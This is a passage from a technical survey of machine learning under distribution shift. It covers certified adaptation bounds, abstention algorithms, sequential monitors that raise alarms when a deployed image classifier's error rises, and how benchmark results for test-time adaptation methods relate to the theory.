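When $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $f$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_{P_t}(h)\le R_{P_t}(f)+R_{P_0}(f)+M(h)$ for every $f$ in the class. Choosing the $f$ with the smallest sum of the two errors gives $R_{P_t}(h)\le\lambda+M(h)$. If there is no shift and the best classifier has an error of 10%, the joint error $\lambda$ is 20%. The standard definition then allows an error of $30\%+\epsilon$, while a learner that keeps $M(h)$ below $\epsilon$ has an error of at most $20\%+\epsilon$.

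### Checking the region of disagreement

The test is easy to picture for some classifiers, such as halfspaces through the origin, which assign one label to each side of a flat boundary according to the sign of $v\cdot x$. Suppose the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a single halfspace labels both domains perfectly. Klivans and colleagues use the source examples to compute an estimate $\hat v$ of its direction. With enough examples, $\hat v$ is, with high probability, within a small distance $\beta$ of the true direction.

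The label of a target input is then uncertain only if some direction within $\beta$ of $\hat v$ would change it. All such inputs satisfy

$$|\hat v\cdot x|\le\beta\|x\|.$$

These inputs form the disagreement region. The learner counts the target inputs in it and rejects the domain if their share exceeds $3\epsilon/4$. The estimated classifier must agree with the true one everywhere else, so its error on an accepted domain is at most that share plus a sampling allowance.

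With two features and $\beta=0.05$, the disagreement region contains the inputs within about 2.9 degrees of the boundary, measured from the origin, which is 3.2% of Gaussian inputs. If $\epsilon=0.05$, the rejection threshold is 3.75%, so a large enough unshifted sample would pass. A domain with a fifth of its inputs in the region would fail. But a domain that had moved far from the boundary would pass, however large the shift, because none of its labels would be in doubt.

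The classifier in this procedure depends only on source data, so acceptance supports keeping the frozen model rather than adapting it. The procedure also relies on its label assumption. In the earlier example of rotating clusters, the inputs look the same after half a turn, so the learner would usually accept a classifier that misclassifies every input.

If the boundary doesn't pass through the origin, it may be so far out that almost every source example has the same label, which leaves little information about where the boundary is. For these cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of features, to check that few target inputs lie far out in any direction. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of moments is polynomial in the number of features, but it can still be large, since 100 features have 4.6 million products of degree four or less.

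Some classes are provably much harder. For classifiers that label a convex set as positive, any such learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ source or target examples when the number of features $d$ is large and the permitted error is at most 10%. At $d=1{,}000$, this formula gives about a trillion examples.

### Extension to neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that predict numbers. Their learner builds a set of features from both source and target inputs, then checks that the averages of products of these features are similar in the two domains. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the target is at most

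$$\min_f L_{P_0}(f) + \min_f\big[L_{P_0}(f)+L_{P_t}(f)\big]+\epsilon,$$

where $L$ is root-mean-square error and $f$ ranges over a class of networks. The second term is the joint error again, so the guarantee is useful only if one network fits both domains.

The proof also requires a limit on how extreme the target labels can be. If the prediction is off by 10,000 on one input in a million, such inputs add 100 to the mean squared error, but a sample of a few thousand inputs would probably contain none of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

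For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time when the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further regularity condition. For deeper networks with more general units, the bound on running time is exponential in $1/\epsilon$ and grows quickly with depth. The algorithm fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression rather than certifying an existing network, and the guarantee for that predictor is relative to the best networks in the class.

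### Abstaining on single inputs

Refusing a whole domain is wasteful if only some of its inputs are unusual. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain on individual inputs instead. They assume that the same labelling function applies in the source and target domains and belongs to a class with finite VC dimension $d$. The target inputs can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary.

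The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the source examples. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with $h$ on all source examples but disagrees on many target inputs, and abstains wherever the two disagree. Rejectron repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the target sample.

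The true labelling function is one of the classifiers the search can find, because it also makes no errors on the source examples. The search therefore could not have stopped while $h$ was still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the target sample. Few inputs from the source domain lead to abstention, because every classifier in the search agrees with $h$ on all the source examples.

For $n$ source examples and $n$ target inputs, let

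$$\epsilon^*=\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{16}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{8d}{n}\ln(2n)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system wrongly answers at most a fraction $2\epsilon^*$ of target inputs and abstains on at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of *source* inputs.

For $d=10$ and 95% confidence, 10,000 examples give limits of 57% on wrong answers and 29% on abstentions. A million examples lower these limits to 6.8% and 3.4%.

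The 6.8% is a share of all target inputs, including those on which the system abstains. If it answers only a tenth of them, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong. The system's abstention rate on the target has no fixed limit, since abstaining on every input may be right when the inputs are entirely new. But if no input is more than six times as common in the target as in the source, as in the earlier fog example, the abstention rate is at most 6 × 3.4%, or about 20%.

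The assumption of error-free labelling matters here too. If the best classifier errs on 1% of inputs in both domains, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%.

When nothing is assumed about the source inputs, refusing a whole domain is as hard computationally as abstaining on single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by converting any learner that refuses whole domains into one that abstains on single inputs. When the original learner refuses a domain, it distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. The conversion strengthens this distinction until it identifies the regions that contain mostly target inputs. Abstaining was already thought to be computationally hard even for halfspaces, so refusing whole domains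 is presumably hard too. This is why the efficient tests assume something about the source, such as Gaussian inputs.

### Repeating the decision along a stream

A single certificate may fail with probability $\delta$. If a system uses $\delta=5\%$ separately for each of $T$ domains, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as the smaller of $5T\%$ and 100%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the system can use $\delta=0.05/T$ for each certificate.

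The table applies to the difference in error between two fixed models, measured on 10,000 independent labelled inputs. The second column assumes that failures are independent. The last column is the allowance that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the measured difference when the total failure probability is 5%.

| Domains | Chance of a failure at 5% each | Failure probability per domain for a 5% total | Sampling allowance |
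|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0005% | 4.9 points |

The allowance only doubles when the number of domains grows from one to 10,000, because it depends on that number through the square root of a logarithm. If the number of domains is unknown, the system can assign domain $t$ a failure probability of $\delta/[t(t+1)]$, since these probabilities sum to $\delta$ over an endless stream.

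Without such a budget, the system can accept more harmful updates than good ones. With a 5% chance of accepting a harmful update allowed on each of 1,000 domains, it could accept 50 harmful updates on average. If it accepts only 60 updates in total, most of them could be harmful.

The certificate from Ariq and colleagues can use one source bound for the whole stream because the bound covers every candidate at once. But they require the operator to fix the baseline before collecting the certification data. If an accepted update becomes the next baseline, those data have influenced the choice of baseline, so the system needs new labelled source data or an additional allowance for that influence. Keeping the frozen model as the baseline avoids this, but the guarantee then doesn't compare a new update with the one already in use.

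An accepted update also has no general guarantee in the next domain. In the two-input experiment, the certificate correctly accepted a model that always answers 1 when 80% of inputs were 1. If the share of 1s falls back to 20%, the same model's error is 57.6 points higher than the baseline's. To keep its guarantee, the system must return to the baseline when the domain changes and wait for enough new inputs to compute another certificate. If it needs 10,000 inputs and the domain lasts 12,000, the update can help on only the last 2,000.

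A certificate can carry over to a future domain $F$ that is close enough to the certified one. If the label probabilities stay the same, applying the MMD inequality from $P_t$ to $F$ gives

$$D_F(h)\le D_{P_t}(h)+B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_t,F)+2a.$$

In the experiment, the certified excess risk was −0.486, with $B=1.358$ and $a=0$. The update is therefore certified to beat the baseline as long as the MMD is below 0.486/1.358 = 0.358, so the share of inputs equal to 1 must stay above about 55%. The true break-even point is 50%. An operator can estimate the MMD once inputs from the future domain arrive, but must still assume that the labels haven't changed.

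Abstention can cover several domains at once if inputs from all of them are available in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues pool the source inputs with inputs from $k$ target domains and run the learner with $\epsilon/(k+1)$ in place of $\epsilon$, so the errors on all the domains add up to at most $\epsilon$. Because the required sample grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, covering nine target domains takes about 100 times as many examples.

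## Monitors that raise an alarm without labels

A certificate is useful only if its bound is tight enough to justify an action, and bounds for unrestricted updates to deep networks are rarely that tight. An operator can instead let the model adapt and run a monitor alongside it. The guarantee then covers the monitor's alarms and requires no proof about the adapted model.

### Bounds that hold at every step

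A monitor checks its evidence after every batch, but ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for repeated checks. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single sample size chosen in advance. If the data are normally distributed and the monitor recomputes the interval after each of 10 equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. The chance rises to about 37% with 100 batches, and a miss is certain if the checking never ends.

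A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. One simple way to build it is to give step $t$ a failure probability of $\delta/[t(t+1)]$, as the previous section did for a series of certificates. For independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average risk at every step is no lower than the observed average loss minus

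$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(t(t+1)/\delta\big)}{2t}}.$$

The losses can have different means, so the bound remains valid while the domain shifts. The table gives the allowance for $\delta=5\%$.

| Labelled inputs | Allowance for one check | Allowance for a check after every input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 24.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |

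Monitors in practice use tighter sequences, whose allowance shrinks when earlier losses predict later ones well.

### The monitor with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor from these bounds in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. It computes an upper bound $U$ on the source risk from held-out labelled data. During deployment it receives the true labels, possibly late, and keeps a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk, the average risk over all steps so far. It raises an alarm when

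$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in risk that the operator tolerates. If the running risk is within the limit, an alarm is possible only if $L_t$ is above the true running risk or $U$ is below the true source risk. The probability of a false alarm at any time is therefore at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. The proof needs independent data and a bounded loss, but it places no restriction on the type of shift.

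In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a digit classifier for a 10-point rise in error. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people can still read the moved digits easily. A test for any change in the inputs could have raised an alarm for the harmless corruptions too.

An operator can shorten the delay caused by the running average by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test triggers, since recent tests exclude the old data. This weakens the guarantee to a bound on the average time to a false alarm, which is at least $1/\delta$ steps if each test has failure probability $\delta$. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 steps therefore requires $\delta=0.0001$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to harmful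 shifts, and its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

### Replacing the losses with a score

Without labels, a monitor can't compute losses. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for a fixed model by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. Its estimates of error size can be inaccurate as long as they usually rank high-error inputs above low-error ones. The paper's monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold.

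Schirmer and colleagues extended this to models that keep adapting. They compare the source model's risk on the source with the running risk of the whole sequence of models,

$$\bar R_t = \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t R_k(\theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the model that predicts at step $k$ and $R_k(\theta_k)$ is its expected loss given the earlier inputs. A confidence sequence can handle the changing model because it only needs each observed loss to be correct on average given the past.

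In place of a second model, they use the adapting model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its leading class. The monitor flags an input when this score exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$. For 0-1 loss, let $F_k$ be the share of inputs flagged at step $k$, $A_k$ the share flagged although the prediction is right (false positives), and $M_k$ the share not flagged although the prediction is wrong (false negatives). The error rate is the share flagged, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives:

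$$R_k(\theta_k) = F_k - A_k + M_k.$$

The operator can observe only $F_k$. The method therefore assumes that, at every step $t$,

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t A_k \le A_0 + \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t M_k,$$

where $A_0$ is the source model's false-positive share on source data. In other words, false positives can rise above their source level by at most the share of errors that the score misses. Substituting this into the average error rate gives

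$$\bar R_t \ge \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t F_k - A_0.$$

The monitor can estimate the right-hand side from unlabelled test inputs and labelled source data. It uses a lower confidence bound on the right-hand side as $L_t$ in the same alarm rule. If the assumption holds, the probability of a false alarm (one raised while the running risk is within the limit) is at most the chosen level, which was 20% in the experiments.

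For 0-1 loss, the assumption is the final inequality rearranged, so the two are equivalent. Amoukou and colleagues make the stricter assumption that false positives don't rise at all. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as squared error, the bound needs an extra factor below 1 and is looser.

### A small example

Suppose a two-class model misclassifies 10% of source inputs, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the score flags 12% of source inputs. The table shows three streams, ignoring sampling error, with all figures given as percentages of inputs.

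| | Source | Fog | Cautious model | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 7 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged but right | 5 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| Not flagged but wrong | 3 | 8 | 3 | 85 |
| Total flagged | 12 | 35 | 35 | 12 |
| Lower bound on error (total flagged minus 5) | 7 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| True error | 10 | 33 | 13 | 90 |
| Assumption holds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alarm (bound above 15) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

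In fog, false positives double, but missed errors offset the increase, and the alarm is correct. With the cautious model, the alarm is false, because the model is unsure about many inputs that it classifies correctly and its error is within the limit. The monitor flags 35% of inputs in both cases, so an operator without labels can't distinguish them.

When the labels are reversed, the scores are the same as on the source, so the monitor never raises an alarm even though the error is 90%. The assumption still holds because missed errors only make it easier to satisfy. The theorem therefore protects against false alarms, but the monitor can still miss any failure that leaves the model confident.

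Sampling error delays the alarm. On the foggy stream, with 1,000 labelled source examples and the simple confidence sequence above, a monitor with labels raises an alarm after about 365 inputs and one without labels after about 2,100. These figures assume that the observed shares match the table, and they allow a failure probability of 15% for the sequence and 2.5% for each of the two source estimates. The monitor without labels takes longer because there is a 3-point gap between the bound and the true error, and because $A_0$ has to be estimated.

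### Setting the threshold

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold on labelled source data by maximising the F1 score,

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}},$$

where TP is the number of errors the score flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of missed errors. On the source in the example, F1 is 14/22, or 0.64.

A fixed threshold would soon fail for a method such as Tent, because the model becomes more confident with each update and fewer inputs exceed the threshold. After every update, the monitor runs the new model on the same source examples and chooses the threshold again. This means processing up to 1,000 extra source images with each test batch. Using 100 instead made little difference, apart from a slight delay under a gradual shift. The new threshold suits the adapted model on source data, but only the assumption justifies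 using it in the new domain.

### Alarms in the experiments

Schirmer and colleagues monitored Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, which all adapt without labels, with a tolerance of 5 points. They used four streams:

| Stream | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | None | No alarm |
| ImageNet-C, strongest Gaussian noise | Sudden and severe | Alarm within 25 batches of 32 |
| Yearbook portraits, trained on 1930–1969 and tested on 1970–2013 | Moderate | Alarm |
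| Satellite images (FMoW-Time), trained on 2002–2014 and tested on 2015–2017 | Gradual | Error rose but stayed within the limit; no alarm |

As the noise on ImageNet increased step by step, the label-free bound closely followed the bound that used labels. Treating the uncertainty score as the loss worked much worse. It raised a false alarm for CoTTA on unshifted ImageNet and missed the rise in error on Yearbook for every adaptation method. The monitor from Amoukou and colleagues, designed for fixed models, also raised a false alarm for CoTTA and missed the severe noise for three of the five models tested.

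The researchers used the labels to check their assumption. It held in most steps, with small violations early in the satellite stream. It failed throughout for the unadapted source model under the strongest noise.

They also used a very high learning rate to make Tent collapse, until it gave every image the same label. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it used the collapsed model's own scores. The recalibrated threshold probably explains this. A collapsed model is wrong on almost all source images too, so the threshold with the best F1 score flags nearly everything. A model that fails only on the new domain would not trigger this safeguard.

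The uncertainty score was too weak for two methods that adapt only the final layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts. Replacing the score with the distance from an input's features to the nearest class prototype gave a tighter bound. But an operator would need labels from the stream to know which score satisfies the assumption. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the detection delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

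### Adding a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* removes the assumption by using a small number of true labels at each step. Another model, or the monitored model itself, supplies artificial labels for the remaining inputs, and the true labels correct the resulting bias. Suppose the error on the unlabelled inputs is 20% when measured with artificial labels. On the labelled inputs, it is 18% with artificial labels and 26% with true labels. The corrected estimate is 20 + (26 − 18) = 28%.

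This estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the artificial labels are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same domain. Better artificial labels reduce the estimate's variance, which shortens the delay.

In a test with gradually increasing noise on CIFAR-10 images, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm, but the monitored model was fixed, and they had designed their threshold calibration for models that adapt.

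### Betting that nothing has changed

Another kind of monitor tests whether the model's outputs have changed but does not bound the error. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) combines such a test with an adaptation method called POEM.

Before deployment, POEM records the entropies of the frozen model's predictions on unlabelled source inputs. During deployment, it converts each new entropy $Z_j$ into its position $u_j$ in that source distribution, so an entropy higher than 70% of the source entropies has $u_j=0.7$. If the distribution of entropies has not changed, $u_j$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its mean is 0.5.

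The test is a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. Before each input arrives, the system chooses a stake $\epsilon_j$ between −2 and 2, using only earlier inputs. A positive stake is a bet that the next entropy will be above the source median, and a negative stake that it will be below. The wealth then changes to

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\,\big[1+\epsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\big].$$

With a stake of 1, $u_j=0.7$ multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and $u_j=0.3$ multiplies it by 0.8. If every entropy were at the 70th percentile, this stake would bring the wealth to 100 after 26 inputs.

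If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1, whatever the staking strategy. This remains true if the player stops on reaching 100, so the chance of ever reaching 100 can be at most 1%, since a higher chance would make the expected wealth exceed 1. More generally, Ville's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(S_j\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } j\big)\le\alpha.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream is therefore at most $\alpha$. Many of the tighter confidence sequences come from the same inequality.

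POEM learns the stake by online gradient descent. After $t$ inputs, the logarithm of its wealth is at most of order $\sqrt t$ below that of the best fixed stake within a set range. If the mean of $u_j$ settles away from 0.5, the logarithm for the best fixed stake grows in proportion to $t$, which eventually exceeds this gap, so the test eventually detects the change. But if the model becomes more certain about some inputs and less certain about others, the mean may stay at 0.5, and this bet is then not expected to increase the wealth.

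### From the bet to the update

POEM also uses the stake to adapt the model. The betting factor $1+\epsilon_j(u-0.5)$ doubles as an estimate of the new probability density of $u$. Adding up this density from 0 to $u$ gives

$$Q(u)=\tfrac12\epsilon_j u^2+\big(1-\tfrac12\epsilon_j\big)u,$$

which estimates the entropy's position within the *new* distribution. POEM takes the source entropy at position $Q(u_j)$ as a target $\tilde Z_j$ and makes a gradient step on $\tfrac12(Z_j-\tilde Z_j)^2$. The full version ignores inputs with high entropy and gives more weight to those with low entropy. Like Tent, it updates only the normalisation layers.

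With a stake of 1, an entropy at the 70th percentile has a target at the 59.5th, so the update makes the model more confident. With a stake of −1, an entropy at the 30th percentile has a target at the 40.5th, so the update makes the model less confident. With a stake of zero, the target equals the current entropy and the model doesn't change. Tent, by contrast, keeps lowering the entropy even without a shift.

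On unshifted ImageNet, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 79.95% under POEM, and the squared change in its weights was 0.17. Under Tent, its accuracy fell to 79.63%, the squared change was 5.90, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.4 to 8.9 points. The next table shows average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, with one image per update.

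| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 31.4% | 51.7% |
| Tent | 25.5% | 62.2% |
| SAR | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| EATA | 38.6% | 64.1% |
| POEM | 38.9% | 67.4% |

The transformer improved on every corruption, but the ResNet-50 did worse than the frozen model on four of them. On snow, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 21.6%. On longer streams of 112,500 corrupted CIFAR images, POEM performed about as well as the other methods.

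### What the betting guarantee covers

Ville's inequality limits POEM's false alarms but not its loss of accuracy. Bar and colleagues describe POEM as doing no harm when there is no shift. They prove that under an ideal bet the target entropy equals the current entropy, so the model needs no update. When the stake is learned, the evidence that POEM does no harm is experimental.

The false-alarm guarantee protects against false alarms about a change in domain only if the monitor uses the frozen model's entropies. If the monitor uses the adapted model's entropies, the null hypothesis is that they follow the frozen model's source distribution. Any update that changes the entropies makes this hypothesis false, even if the domain stays the same.

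The source distribution also comes from a finite sample. If $n$ source inputs define it, the mean of $u_j$ on unshifted data typically differs from 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$. With the best fixed stake, this error is enough to raise the wealth to 100 after about $9n$ inputs. Bar and colleagues used 12,500 source images and tested on at most 37,500 unshifted ones, too few for this to matter, but a deployed system could process far more. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes a test that doesn't treat the source distribution as known exactly. It bets on the rank of each new value, using probabilities that it updates from earlier ranks. The test also limits the stake so that no single input can reduce the wealth by more than three quarters.

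No theorem guarantees that POEM improves accuracy under a real shift. With an ideal bet, the targets would move the new entropies onto the source distribution by the shortest route, but matching the source entropies doesn't imply matching the source accuracy. If heavy fog makes some signs unreadable, the model should be less certain, and restoring its old confidence would hide that uncertainty. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in class proportions can trigger unnecessary adaptation.

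### When adaptation hides the evidence

POEM's updates are designed to remove the difference that its bets detect. When Bar and colleagues slightly brightened the ImageNet images, the wealth reached about $10^{200}$ without adaptation but levelled off with it. Steady wealth can therefore mean that the model has recovered, or only that its confidence looks normal again.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of feedback in time-series forecasting, where the true values arrive later and the system learns from them. The same forecast errors drove both the updates and a betting monitor. The monitor's guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Its nominal false-alarm limit was 5%, but it raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on data without added corruption.

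They traced one cause of false alarms to overlapping forecasts, using a simulation in which nothing changed. Each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so consecutive errors were strongly correlated. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Adaptation could also cause false alarms. In a separate simulation, the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs while the system was still learning the noise level, but in at most 3 runs when the noise level was fixed.

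Correlated inputs would cause a similar problem for POEM, which Han and colleagues didn't test. If one video frame has high entropy, the next probably does too, so a player can win by betting on a repeat even when the domain hasn't changed. The guarantee from Schirmer and colleagues also assumes that the inputs in the stream are independent.

In the forecasting experiments, the adapting model also adjusted to a sustained change within one forecast period, and after that its errors no longer showed the change. The frozen model's errors stayed high and could still have triggered a later alarm. An operator can keep this signal by running the frozen model alongside the adapted one, which requires a second prediction for every input.

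## How benchmark results relate to the theory

A benchmark measures errors on particular streams for which the researchers have labels, whereas a theorem covers every stream that satisfies its assumptions. A benchmark result therefore supports a theorem only if the stream satisfies those assumptions and the theorem covers the method as the researchers ran it.

### The usual test

The most common test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) to the ImageNet validation photographs. Researchers normally use the highest of its five severity levels. The model predicts on each batch as it arrives, and researchers score its predictions against the labels. Some reset the model before each corruption, while others run all 15 in a fixed order without resets.

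This design satisfies several assumptions automatically. Each corrupted photograph keeps its original label, and the class proportions are the same for every corruption. But the stream jumps from one corruption to the next, so the proofs for gradual shift don't apply. Importance weighting doesn't apply either, because the distributions don't overlap.

*MoASE++* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a vision transformer on three such streams in fixed order. The table gives percentage error rates. ViDA adds small trainable modules to the network, and TCA tries to preserve how the classes are arranged in feature space.

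| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.8 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 32.1 | 23.5 |
| CoTTA | 54.8 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| ViDA | 43.4 | 27.3 | 20.7 |
| TCA | 42.7 | 27.1 | 17.5 |
| MoASE++ | 39.7 | 24.7 | 13.7 |

MoASE++'s 16.1-point gain on ImageNet-C is over the frozen model, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as an improvement over earlier methods. The gain over TCA is 3.0 points. Despite its average gains, MoASE++ made slightly more errors than the frozen model on brightness, the mildest corruption, on both ImageNet-C (27.1% against 26.4%) and CIFAR-100-C (13.9% against 11.8%).

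Error rates from different papers are hard to compare because the frozen models differ. The frozen vision transformer is 44.2% accurate on ImageNet-C here, but 51.7% accurate in the POEM experiments and 49.8% in Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* covers a wider range of shifts, and the next table gives its accuracies in percent. In the irregular stream, corruptions return unpredictably. LAION-C contains newer synthetic distortions, and ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of objects.

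| Method | ImageNet-C, structured | ImageNet-C, irregular | LAION-C | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 49.8 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| CoTTA | 50.0 | 49.4 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| SAR | 58.3 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| EATA | 59.5 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| DPCore | 60.5 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| TALOR | 55.9 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 49.0 |

TALOR, Yang and colleagues' method, corrects the features of a frozen network. EATA beat the frozen model on all five streams. SAR gained 8.5 points on the structured stream but fell below the frozen model on the irregular one, which has the same kinds of corruption. A bound that depends only on which domains occur can't explain this difference.

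### Streams where little should change

Adaptation has no shift to correct when the domain hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues measured 84.48% accuracy for the frozen model on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs. Ten adaptation methods changed that accuracy by −0.32 to +0.36 percentage points, a net difference of at most 18 photographs.

They also created streams with label shift alone, in which the most common class was up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The accuracy of the seven methods they tested changed by between −0.50 and +0.26 points. The small losses are reassuring, but none of the methods gained much, even though in theory reweighting the outputs by the new class proportions should raise accuracy if the model's probabilities are good.

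Both tests are mild. A stream of 5,000 images is only 79 batches of 64, and collapse can take thousands of batches. The vision transformer also normalises each image separately, so the tests do not replace batch statistics, which is the step most sensitive to class proportions. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, found that existing methods did poorly under label shift even with the best settings and suitable source models.

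### What each kind of method assumes

Niu and colleagues classify methods by their training signal and by the part of the model that changes, but a guarantee depends on the kind of shift the update can correct. The table matches each of four common kinds of update with the closest theorem from earlier sections.

| Update | Works if | Closest theorem | Does it cover the method as run? |
|---|---|---|---|
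| Replacing normalisation statistics | The shift moves and rescales each feature, and class proportions stay the same | Error of recentring for two Gaussian clusters | Only in the toy model |
| Entropy minimisation | The entropy gradient points broadly the same way as the true gradient | Recovery time with an aligned proxy | No |
| Teacher–student averaging | The teacher's labels are mostly right and stay right | Gradual self-training | No |
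| Correcting class proportions | Only the class proportions change | Regret under online label shift | Yes, for some methods |

For normalisation statistics, a short calculation shows when the replacement is exact. Suppose a feature has value $u$ on the source, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the shift turns it into $au+b$ with $a>0$. The new mean is $am+b$ and the new standard deviation is $as$, so

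$$\frac{(au+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{u-m}{s}.$$

If this holds for every feature in the first normalisation layer, the later layers receive the same inputs they would have received on the source. Real corruptions fit this pattern to different degrees. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested the replacement alone on a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 16.9% on images with reduced contrast and from 59.1% to 65.3% on brightened images, but fell from 17.9% to 15.1% on images with defocus blur.

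Entropy minimisation improves accuracy beyond what replacing the statistics achieves. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, accuracy was 18.2% for the frozen ResNet-50, 31.7% after replacing the statistics, and 42.9% with Tent, which also minimises entropy. The recovery-time theorem doesn't cover this further gain because entropy doesn't meet its assumptions. Measured gradient alignment makes the gain plausible, but it doesn't make the theorem apply.

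Teacher–student methods usually take one gradient step per batch towards soft labels, but the theorem for gradual self-training requires hard labels and full retraining on each domain.

When class proportions shift, the regret bound for online regression covers deep networks, but not methods that assume equal class shares. The only deep-network method with a closely matching theorem therefore addresses a shift that the standard corruption benchmark does not include.

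### Tuning with the test labels

Researchers with test labels can try several settings for an adaptation method, such as different learning rates, and report the best result, but an operator doesn't have those labels. Zhao and colleagues found that poor choices of learning rate and number of steps could reduce Tent's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by up to 59.2%.

In benchmark tests, even with labels for every batch, picking the model that did best on the current batch could leave a worse starting point for later ones. The comparison model in a regret bound can change at every step without affecting the next step, but an adapting model starts each update from the result of the previous one.

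*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings from 8 or 16 candidates. The table shows the resulting percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to give consistent outputs for altered copies of an image. MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets.

| Basis for the choice | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
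|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent predictions | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Accuracy on source data | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

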